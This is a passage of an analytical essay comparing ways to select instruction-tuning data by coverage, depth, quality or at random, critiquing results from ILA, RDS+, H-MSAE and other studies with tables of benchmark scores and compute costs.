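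The regression may also not separate coverage from depth as cleanly as the team intended. If the two had varied independently across the 36 sets, the published standard errors would imply an R² of about 0.47. The reported R² is much higher, so coverage and depth must have been strongly correlated, unless the table contains a mistake. Some of the effect attributed to one could then be due to the other.

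Another of the paper's experiments favours coverage. Wu and colleagues compared six training sets that differed in how common their examples' tags were. As the average frequency of the tags fell from 2,227 to 444, validation loss fell from 1.101 to 1.067. The average number of tags per example also rose, from 6.5 to 8.4, but sets built to differ in their number of tags showed no steady trend in loss, so the rarity of the tags is the likelier cause.

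### Why the fit may favour coverage

The validation set is a random sample of the same pool, so a training set with wider coverage also resembles the validation set more closely. Suppose four patches hold 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the pool. A training set drawn only from the largest patch covers the patches that 50% of validation examples come from, and adding the other patches in order of size raises that share to 75%, 90% and 100%. Validation loss would probably fall even if wider coverage didn't help the model with unfamiliar tasks.

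Starting from the most crowded patches ties the number of patches even more closely to the share of the validation set they represent. None of the narrow sets came from rare patches, so the two always rose together. Comparing a set drawn from crowded patches with one drawn from the same number of sparse patches would help to separate them. If coverage itself matters, both sets should do about equally well.

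Because every set had 20,000 examples, broader coverage also meant fewer examples per patch. A set could have 20 examples from each of 1,000 patches or two from each of 10,000. The regression therefore most directly supports the practical advice to spread a fixed number of examples across the pool rather than concentrate them, at least if the test has the same range of tasks.

Because the set size was fixed, the regression also can't predict by itself how loss falls with more data. That would require measuring how coverage grows as examples are added. If doubling a small random set raised its coverage by 50%, the equation would predict a 5.6% fall in loss. If doubling a much larger set raised coverage by only 5%, the predicted fall would be 0.7%. Gains would then shrink because coverage was growing more slowly. This explanation is plausible, but it applies the equation well beyond the sets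 used to fit it. The equation also has no term for irreducible loss, so it can't hold indefinitely.

Wu and colleagues report the fit on the same 36 sets they used to estimate it. With only two measures, this inflates the R² very little. The design of the sets is a bigger concern. They were all the same size, came from the same pool and were designed to differ in coverage and depth, so their losses had few other reasons to vary. Coverage and depth would probably explain less in a comparison of public instruction sets, where the quality and style of the answers also differ. The sets also overlap, because each broader group of patches contains all the narrower ones. The standard errors were calculated as if the sets were independent, so they may be too small.

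The researchers name two other sources of error. The embeddings may place some instructions wrongly, and flattening them onto a two-dimensional map may distort coverage. Such errors would usually weaken the measured relationship, so the true one could be stronger.

### Keeping the deepest example in each cell

The team's selection method, Information Landscape Approximation (ILA), is designed to reproduce the pool's "landscape" with far fewer examples. The landscape is the map of embeddings with each point's depth as its height. To choose N examples, ILA divides the occupied part of the map into N cells and keeps the deepest example in each.

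Suppose a developer wants four examples from a pool of twelve. ILA draws a two-by-two grid:

| Cell | Depths of the examples in it | Depth of the one ILA keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Poetry | 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Law | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chemistry | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The selection covers all four cells and has a total value of 2.4 under the theory. The four deepest examples in the pool are two from arithmetic and two from poetry, and their total value is only 1.7. Four random examples would cover 2.6 cells on average, usually including arithmetic.

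ILA puts coverage before depth. It keeps the chemistry example, even though it is the shallowest in the pool, because there are no others to choose from in that remote part of the map. It would keep the example even if its low depth came from a nonsensical answer.

Selecting by depth also becomes less strict as the selection grows. With 2 million instructions spread evenly over the map, choosing 10,000 means keeping the best of 200 in each cell, which has an average rank of 0.995. Choosing 500,000 means keeping the best of four, with an average rank of 0.8. A random example has an average rank of 0.5. Any advantage that depth gives over random selection should therefore shrink as the selection approaches the size of the pool.

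### Chat results from 10,000 to 500,000 examples

Wu and colleagues compared ILA with random selection and with Deita, which selects complex and varied examples. They chose sets of 10,000 to 500,000 examples from the pool of about 2 million, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them, and tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

ILA did better than both alternatives on both benchmarks, whether the sets had the same number of examples or the same number of answer tokens. Its lead therefore doesn't simply come from longer answers giving the model more to train on. Random selection kept improving up to 500,000 examples. Deita's advantage over random selection shrank as the sets grew, and in some cases Deita did worse.

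Wu and colleagues also measured the coverage and depth of the chosen sets. As the random sets grew, their coverage rose while their depth hardly changed, so the team concludes that adding random examples helps mainly by expanding coverage. This fits the theory, but the model also trained for longer on the larger sets. With three passes over the data and 128 examples per update, it made about 230 updates on a set of 10,000 examples and about 11,700 on a set of 500,000.

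Deita's sets had lower coverage than random ones and were no deeper, which could explain why the method did worse. ILA's sets scored highest on both measures, as expected, since ILA chooses examples by those measures. These scores don't show which of the two improved the models.

The paper describes ILA's results as "accelerated scaling", but its gains also shrink. The team ran the method on three Qwen models of different sizes, with these AlpacaEval 2.0 scores:

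| Examples | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 6.57 | 11.68 |
| 20,000 | 3.08 | 7.75 | 13.38 |
| 50,000 | 4.35 | 8.02 | 13.77 |

For Qwen2-7B, doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples added 1.7 points. Going from 20,000 to 50,000 added about 0.3 points per doubling. The 3-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern, while the smallest one gained more from the later examples. On a test of 805 questions, differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. Better selection seems to get a model to a given score with fewer examples, but these results don't show that it prevents the slowdown in gains.

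On Arena-Hard, models trained on the full pool sometimes did worse than models trained on smaller subsets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning the many shallow examples in regions that also have deep ones. However, their theory doesn't predict a decline. Adding a shallow example to a region doesn't change the region's deepest example, so the value of the set should stay the same.

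Something besides coverage and depth must explain part of the results. The pool combines collections of different ages and from different writers, and some of their answers may be poor. Dong and colleagues also found that mixing all their mathematics, code and chat data lowered chat scores. ILA might therefore help partly by leaving out harmful examples as well as redundant ones.

### A clearer gain in mathematics

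The most precise results come from a separate test on mathematics. Wu and colleagues combined MetaMath with three collections of long solutions written by QwQ, a reasoning model. Removing duplicates left about 650,000 examples. They fine-tuned Qwen-Math-7B on subsets of this pool and tested it on the MATH benchmark.

| Selection method | 20,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
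| Random | 56.4% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| ILA | 62.2% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Difference in points | 5.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |

With ILA, 20,000 examples gave better results than 100,000 random ones. If the team used all 5,000 problems in MATH's test set, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The half-point drop in the random results between 50,000 and 100,000 examples is small enough to be due to chance.

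ILA's accuracy rose by about 1.2 points each time the training set doubled, with no sign of a plateau up to 100,000 examples. Its lead didn't narrow as the sets grew, although the number of examples to choose from in each cell fell from about 32 to about 6. If choosing the deepest example were the main source of the gain, some narrowing would be likely.

The team suggests that depth matters more for mathematics because it demands more reasoning. The mixture of sources is another possible explanation. MetaMath's solutions are usually short, while QwQ's include long exploratory reasoning, which Ren and colleagues found can make a very large difference to accuracy. If ILA chose more of QwQ's solutions than random selection did, their style could account for some of the gain.

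To help show where the gain comes from, a control could divide the map in the same way but keep a random example from each cell. This would preserve ILA's coverage without selecting for depth. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) reports no benefit from taking the hardest examples within each cluster, which is a reason to doubt that depth would add much. But difficulty measures such as perplexity differ from ILA's depth score, so the finding may not carry over.

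Wu and colleagues also compared ILA with few other methods. They treat Deita as representative of methods that rank examples by quality, complexity and diversity, and in mathematics they compared ILA only with random selection. They didn't test simple alternatives such as taking an equal number of examples from each cluster of embeddings. Their count of training tokens also excludes the computation used to choose the data. ILA needs tags from a language model for every example in the pool, as well as the example's loss before and after a trial fine-tuning.

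### Another test with sets of equal size

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who created Infinity Instruct Subject, ran a similar experiment with a different outcome measure in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*. They drew 20,000-example subsets with different levels of coverage and depth from their own generated data, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each subset, and tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

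Scores on both benchmarks rose with coverage and with depth. The researchers conclude that, for sets of tens of thousands of examples, performance "may be more sensitive" to coverage. This conclusion agrees with the regression on validation loss. The benchmarks are in some ways a better test, because their questions did not come from the training pool and the team had removed generated instructions that closely resembled questions in AlpacaEval. All the data also came from the same generation process, so differences between answer writers are less of a problem.

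R² only weakly supports the conclusion about sensitivity. A high R² means the results lie close to the fitted line, but the line may be nearly flat. Comparing sensitivity would require measuring how much the score changes for a given change in coverage or depth. Even that comparison would depend on the units, since doubling the number of occupied cells and doubling a depth score are not obviously equivalent.

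The two experiments also define depth differently. Du and colleagues multiply the logarithm of an example's number of tags by the base model's loss per token, so an example with a single tag always has a depth of zero (log 1 = 0). They don't use the drop in loss after a trial fine-tuning or rank examples against their neighbours.

The three invented examples from the discussion of depth rank differently under this measure. The autumn poem has two tags and a base loss of 2.0, giving it a depth of 1.39. The hard equation has five tags and a loss of 0.8, giving it a depth of 1.29, and the padded equation has a depth of 0.42. The poem is now the deepest, whereas the hard equation ranked first under the score ILA uses. Depth seems to matter less than coverage in both experiments, but the two teams measured different properties as depth.

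Du and colleagues also compared 50,000 random examples from their original pool with 50,000 from the seeds they had chosen for rare tags, many tags or high difficulty. Using the seeds raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.5 to 6.4 and the Arena-Hard score from 3.5 to 3.9. Arena-Hard has 500 questions, so the difference in its score is well within the noise.

This seems to modestly support choosing by coverage and depth together. One of the selection rules favoured a small drop in loss, the opposite of ILA's rule, but it selected only a small share of the seeds and probably had little influence on the result.

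## Does choosing data for coverage beat choosing at random?

Choosing data for coverage sometimes beats choosing at random, usually by one to three points, though part of the gain often comes from also choosing better or longer answers. When the pool is already balanced, a random sample covers it well, so selecting for coverage has little left to improve.

Selection experiments test coverage more strictly than correlations across existing instruction sets, because those sets may also differ in subject or in who wrote the answers. Researchers change only the rule for choosing examples, keeping the pool, the number of examples, the base model and the training settings the same, and see whether the trained model improves. NovelSelect and Information Landscape Approximation both beat random selection in such experiments, but the teams that designed these methods also ran the tests.

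### Six methods against five random draws

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known independent test. Researchers had designed most selection methods on pools of 10,000 to 300,000 examples. Xia and colleagues used OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, which has about 440,000 conversations.

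They used six methods to choose 10,000 examples from each pool, and also drew five random samples of the same size. Two of the methods aim for diversity. ZIP looks for examples that make the set hard to compress, and DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples that are far from those already chosen. The other four score examples one by one:

- **SelectIT** has the model rate each example and takes its certainty into account.
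- **Cross-entropy** prefers examples with high loss.
- **IFD** prefers answers that the request does little to make predictable.
- **LESS** prefers examples whose gradients resemble those of a reference set.

The table shows how far each method's average over the benchmarks was from the mean of the five random draws, in points.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
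|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP | −0.1 | +0.7 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| DiverseEvol | +0.5 | +1.5 | −1.3 | +0.5 |
| SelectIT | −1.2 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| Cross-entropy | −5.4 | −4.1 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| IFD | −4.3 | −3.0 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
| LESS | −2.2 | −2.6 | +0.2 | −5.3 |

Only five of the 24 results beat the best of the five random draws, each by less than a point. Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random, with p-values from 0.30 to 0.92. That test is weak, and less informative than the comparison with the five random draws, because it seems to pool scores from different benchmarks. Qwen scored around 80 on GSM8K and below 40 on IFEval, and with differences that large, the test would miss a steady gain of two points.

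The two diversity methods were slightly better than random on average, and the other four were worse. The team therefore divided OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each one. This improved six of eight results, by up to 4.9 points, and recovered much of what selecting by score had lost, but all eight stayed below the random average.

Choosing by length within each cluster worked better. With Llama, it beat the random average by 3.2 points on OpenHermes and 2.2 points on WildChat, but it brought no clear gain with Qwen.

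Later work supports the warning that selection methods may not carry over to new settings. *Chasing Random* (2024) concludes that selection strategies are so inconsistent that they risk doing worse than random sampling. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best single selection rule changed with the task and model size, and that random subsets averaged within about 1.2 points of the full pool on reasoning tests. But newer methods have beaten random selection by wider margins than the methods in the 2024 test did, particularly when the developer knows which tasks matter.

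### Choosing examples that resemble the target tasks

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, worked with a much larger pool of 5.8 million examples. It contained the source datasets for Tülu 2, an earlier version of the Tülu 3 recipe, before anyone had reduced them to a balanced mixture. Their most successful method, RDS+, has three steps:

1. The base model reads every example in the pool. For each token, its last layer produces a list of numbers, and RDS+ averages these lists into one embedding. Later tokens count more, because the model has read more of the text by then. In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.
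2. The model does the same for sample questions from each target task, from 8 for GSM8K to 500 for SQuAD.
3. The sample questions take turns. Each one claims the unused example in the pool with the highest cosine similarity. When there are several target tasks, the tasks take turns too.

The team chose 326,000 examples, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them, and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks.

| Training set | Average score |
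|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across source datasets | 47.5 |
| Tülu 2's own mixture, chosen by people | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 |

Training on the selected examples, about 6% of the pool, worked roughly as well as training on the whole pool, with averages of 50.8 and 50.9. When RDS+ selected more than a million examples, training on them beat training on the whole pool.

RDS+ selects data for relevance to known tasks rather than coverage of all tasks. Its sample questions came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, but the two sets were separate. Using Arena-Hard questions as the target worked almost as well with the Tülu 2 pool, scoring 50.4.

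Choosing data for the wrong tasks can be much worse than choosing at random. With the Tülu 3 pool and a newer base model, RDS+ averaged 76.1 when it used questions from the right benchmarks and 67.3 when it used questions from Arena-Hard, while random selection averaged 74.6. The Arena-Hard version had the best AlpacaEval score of all, but it scored 49.4 on multilingual question answering, compared with 71.1 for random selection.

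In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether similarity to the target questions identifies useful examples. They sorted a pool into ten bands by distance from those questions and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. With RDS+ embeddings, closer bands did not reliably give better models. Gradient-based distances predicted the loss on the target questions much better.

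Nayak and colleagues also compared selections of 500 to 10,000 examples. Targeted methods often helped with small selections, but random selection frequently caught up as the sets grew, and the ranking of methods changed with the pool. Their largest set was about a thirtieth the size of the 326,000-example selection, so these results don't contradict the gains from RDS+ at that scale.

### Matching the pool cluster by cluster

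The most direct comparison of coverage with difficulty is by Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, in *Rethinking Data Selection*. They adapted five difficulty scores, most of them originally designed for classification:

- **Perplexity:** how poorly the model predicts the answer.
- **Confidence:** the average probability of the right answer over several epochs of training, where low values mean difficult.
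- **Variability:** how much that probability changes between epochs.
- **Variance of gradients (VoG):** how much the example's gradients change during training.
- **Pointwise usable information (PVI):** how much the request helps to predict the answer, comparing a model trained with requests to one trained without them.

*Rethinking Data Selection* tested the scores on three multiple-choice datasets about everyday situations, training Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B on the hardest 1% to 75% of the data according to each score. Random selection was consistently competitive and often best. An earlier version of the paper stated that difficulty scores "always fall behind random selection". The newer version is more careful, since variability was among the best methods on one of the three datasets.

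To find out why random selection did so well, the team grouped each dataset's embeddings into clusters. They let P be each cluster's share of the full data and Q its share of the chosen subset, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ · Σ P · log(P/M) + ½ · Σ Q · log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the full data. Suppose a pool is 90% arithmetic and 10% poetry. With natural logarithms, four possible subsets score as follows:

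| Subset | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 88% arithmetic, 12% poetry | 0.0005 |
| All arithmetic | 0.036 |
| Half arithmetic, half poetry | 0.102 |
| All poetry | 0.526 |

A subset with no poetry scores better than an even split. The divergence therefore measures how closely a subset resembles its pool, not how many tasks it includes. Random selection has an advantage on this measure because a random sample has the pool's proportions on average. Random selection had the lowest divergence for every dataset, model and subset size.

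Accuracy tended to be higher when divergence was lower, with rank correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. But each correlation combines subsets of different sizes. A subset with 75% of the data will closely resemble the full data and also give the model more to learn from, so size alone would produce some of the correlation. The researchers say they have not established causality.

They then tried choosing for coverage directly, by grouping the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and picking one example at random from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection, as one would expect if random samples already had good coverage.

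The more revealing test used the Tülu 3 mixture, which combines many subjects and sources. The team reduced it to 50,000 examples, trained OLMo-2-7B on subsets of it, and tested the models on MMLU, HumanEval and BBH (a collection of hard reasoning problems).

| Share of data | MMLU, random | MMLU, by cluster | BBH, random | BBH, by cluster | HumanEval, random | HumanEval, by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
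| 1% | 60.9 | 61.6 | 47.4 | 48.6 | 30.8 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 | 62.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 36.5 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 | 62.7 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 | 62.1 | 49.6 | 48.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 | 62.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

Choosing by cluster beat random selection by an average of 0.9 points on MMLU, 0.4 on BBH and 0.9 on HumanEval. It was ahead on MMLU at every size, but the margins are small, and fine-tuning hardly changes MMLU scores. Every method scored between 59.6 and 62.7 at every size, and training on all 50,000 examples gave 62.2.

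On HumanEval, choosing by cluster scored 4.7 points below choosing at random with 5% of the data, but about three points above it from 10% upward. The benchmark is small, and the score for random selection fell by more than five points when the data doubled from 5% to 10%, which must be mostly noise. Training on all the data gave 45.9, well above either method at 25%, so for code the amount of data mattered more than the selection rule.

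The differences are much larger when data is selected by difficulty score. Training on the 1% of examples with the highest perplexity gave scores of 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, compared with 47.4 and 30.8 for a random 1%. Avoiding such failures is the best-supported benefit of coverage here.

### Is it worth picking the hardest example in each cluster?

Pandia and colleagues also tried taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster instead of a random one. This brought no noticeable gain and sometimes lowered accuracy with small subsets. D² pruning, which balances difficulty and diversity in one calculation, also usually did worse than random selection.

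Selecting questions by difficulty has worked better on reasoning data. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), keeping the coding questions that a language model rated hardest improved results by an average of 6% over random filtering. For mathematics, keeping the questions that a language model answered at greatest length worked best, with an average gain of 4%.

*s1* (2025) compared ways of choosing 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 that contained long reasoning. Sampling evenly across subjects scored ten points lower than random selection on one benchmark, but 0.6 and 2.6 points higher on the other two. Selecting for quality, difficulty and diversity together gave the best results. Many easy problems in such a pool may teach a strong model little, so removing them could help more than spreading the selection across subjects.

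The solutions in a pool can also vary. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) used fixed rules to summarise each solution's sequence of reasoning steps, then chose solutions with different sequences. This method gave higher average accuracy than random selection in every comparison on three public collections.

They measured accuracy after a later stage of reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not be visible straight after fine-tuning. They suggest that training on varied solutions leads the model to solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others, which gives reinforcement learning both successes and failures to learn from. In a check of 64 problems, a model trained on diverse solutions had such mixed results on 54.7% of them, compared with 46.9% for a model trained on similar solutions, a difference of five problems.

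### Coverage combined with quality

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest methods, has a clearer lead over random selection, but it doesn't choose for coverage alone. It trains a small network to describe each conversation's embedding using a few of 16,384 features, then favours examples with features that the set still has little of. It also gives more weight to examples with high quality scores and controls how many examples come from each range of lengths.

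They chose 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples and fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3. The table shows an average of benchmark accuracy and judged quality.

| Training set | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at random | 43.3 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| 50,000 by H-MSAE | 46.3 | 58.2 | 61.6 |
| All 939,000 | 44.7 | 57.2 | 56.5 |

For the largest model, the measured advantage of choosing data for coverage over choosing at random is probably too large. The model fine-tuned on random data scored 66.7 on MMLU, while every other 50,000-example selection gave a score of about 78. Its GSM8K score was also unusually low. If both scores had been typical, the advantage would be about 2.3 points instead of 4.3.

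The team also measured the average quality score and effective rank of the chosen sets. Effective rank is similar to the Vendi score and estimates how many independent directions the embeddings span.

| Method | Average quality | Effective rank | Score, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | 4.99 | 158 | 58.2 |
| MIG | 4.60 | 149 | 57.4 |
| #InsTag | 4.05 | 154 | 57.1 |
| Random | 3.85 | 156 | 55.5 |
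| Deita | 3.78 | 150 | 55.2 |

The random set was almost as spread out as the best one, and more spread out than the sets from three methods that explicitly use diversity as a criterion. MIG's set had the lowest effective rank but produced the second-best model. For the 4B model, ranking the methods by example quality gives the same order as ranking them by final score. The two rankings match less closely for the other two model sizes, but the results still suggest that better examples account for much of the gain.

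A separate experiment on the smallest model is consistent with this. The full method scored 46.8, compared with 45.1 without the quality and length rules. Those two rules therefore added about 1.7 points, while the full method beat random selection by 3.0 points in the main experiment. The two experiments used different training settings, so this estimate of the rules' share of that lead is approximate.

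MIG, Chen and colleagues' method, also combines coverage and quality. In their own tests, a model fine-tuned on the 5% of the Tülu 3 pool that MIG selected beat one fine-tuned on the whole pool by 4.59% on human-preference benchmarks, and the two scored similarly on knowledge tests. This fits Cui and colleagues' results, where selection generally improved judged quality more than accuracy.

### A control from Greek

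Differences of one to three points are hard to interpret if chance can produce them too. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, show how large that problem can be. They were training models to reason in Greek and had scored their examples by the structure of the reasoning, mainly by whether it included backtracking and checking. They then compared three training sets:

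| Training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 62,562 examples | 69.5% |
| The 15,607 best-structured examples | 69.5% |
| 15,607 random examples | 69.0% |

They had predicted that selection would beat random choice by more than two points. The half-point difference means little, because when they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, the results were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

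With that much noise, the experiment could easily have missed a useful gain. It was also a weak test of coverage, because the method selected for structure. Fine-tuning itself did not improve accuracy. On the team's 1,000-question Greek test, the original model scored 77.2% and the best of 15 fine-tuned versions scored 76.5%. If the training data doesn't raise a score, choosing that data more carefully probably won't raise it either. The control is most useful as a warning about selection results from a single training run.

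### What selection costs

Random selection requires almost no computation, while some alternatives require more than the training they are meant to save. DiverseEvol took Xia and colleagues five to seven days on eight A100 GPUs. ZIP needs no GPU but took about a week to choose 50,000 examples. The team gave up on another method, Nuggets, because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours even with 40 GPUs.

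Selection time depends mainly on what the method must do with every example in the pool. Cui and colleagues needed about 7 hours on one B200 GPU to select from Tülu 3 using H-MSAE. MIG took almost 37 hours, and a language model spent more than 28 of those writing tags.

Selecting data by difficulty can take more computation than it saves. Confidence, variability and VoG all require training on the full dataset first, and PVI requires doing so twice. Choosing by cluster only requires the model to read the data once, and reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it. If training lasts three epochs, choosing a quarter of the data by cluster and training on it takes about 36% as much computation as training on everything.

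The calculation is less favourable when the pool is much larger than the set. Ivison and colleagues estimate the cost of RDS+ with a formula based on the sizes of the model, the pool and the chosen set. For their pool of 5.8 million, it gives these ratios:

| Examples chosen | Cost of choosing, relative to training on them |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 194 times |
| 326,000 | 6 times |
| 2.5 million | 0.8 times |

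Choosing 326,000 examples with RDS+ and training on them takes as much compute as training on about 2.3 million random ones. The researchers found that RDS+ began to justify its extra compute at roughly 326,000 examples and was significantly better than random selection for the same compute beyond that. Their formula seems to count two passes over the pool, although one should be enough, so the real threshold may be lower.

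Yin and Rush (2024) had earlier concluded in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* that many powerful selection methods almost never make the best use of a fixed compute budget. They found that the model being trained should be about five times as large as the selecting model for perplexity methods, and ten times as large for gradient methods. Smaller selectors can work well. When Ivison and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose the data, eight trained models averaged 61.9, compared with 63.0 for the best selector they tried. A developer can also reduce the compute needed per selection by reusing the same embeddings for several selections.

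### When is a random sample enough?

A random sample contains each kind of example in about the same proportion as the pool. This gives good coverage if those proportions suit the model's tasks and the sample is large enough to include the rare kinds. Small random samples miss many rare kinds, so choosing for coverage should help most when the set is small or a few kinds of example dominate the pool.

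Two collections, FLAN and Open Orca, supply 94% of the Tülu 2 pool, while Code Alpaca, a set of programming examples, supplies 0.34%. A random sample of 326,000 examples includes about 1,100 from Code Alpaca, but a sample balanced across sources includes all 20,000. Balancing raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.5 and the coding score from 25.7 to 32.2. It requires only knowing which dataset each example came from, so it is a sensible baseline for any coverage method that needs more computation.

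Balancing also leaves fewer examples of the common kinds. More than half of the full Tülu 3 pool comes from one mathematics collection. Balancing that pool raised the coding score from 76.4 to 87.2 but lowered the GSM8K score from 81.2 to 76.0, and the overall average barely changed. Whether the balanced sample is better depends on how much the developer cares about each task.

A developer can instead try to find the best proportions by experiment. In *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, Zhang, Wang and Li (2026) use trial runs to predict how many examples to take from each subject, then rank the examples within each subject. They found that examples from different subjects often helped more together than separately, while examples from the same subject tended to be redundant. Their method beat eight others, including one that samples from every subject, by 20 to 54%. These percentages compare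 the methods' gains over the base model, so if another method gained two points, a 20% advantage would be worth 0.4 points.
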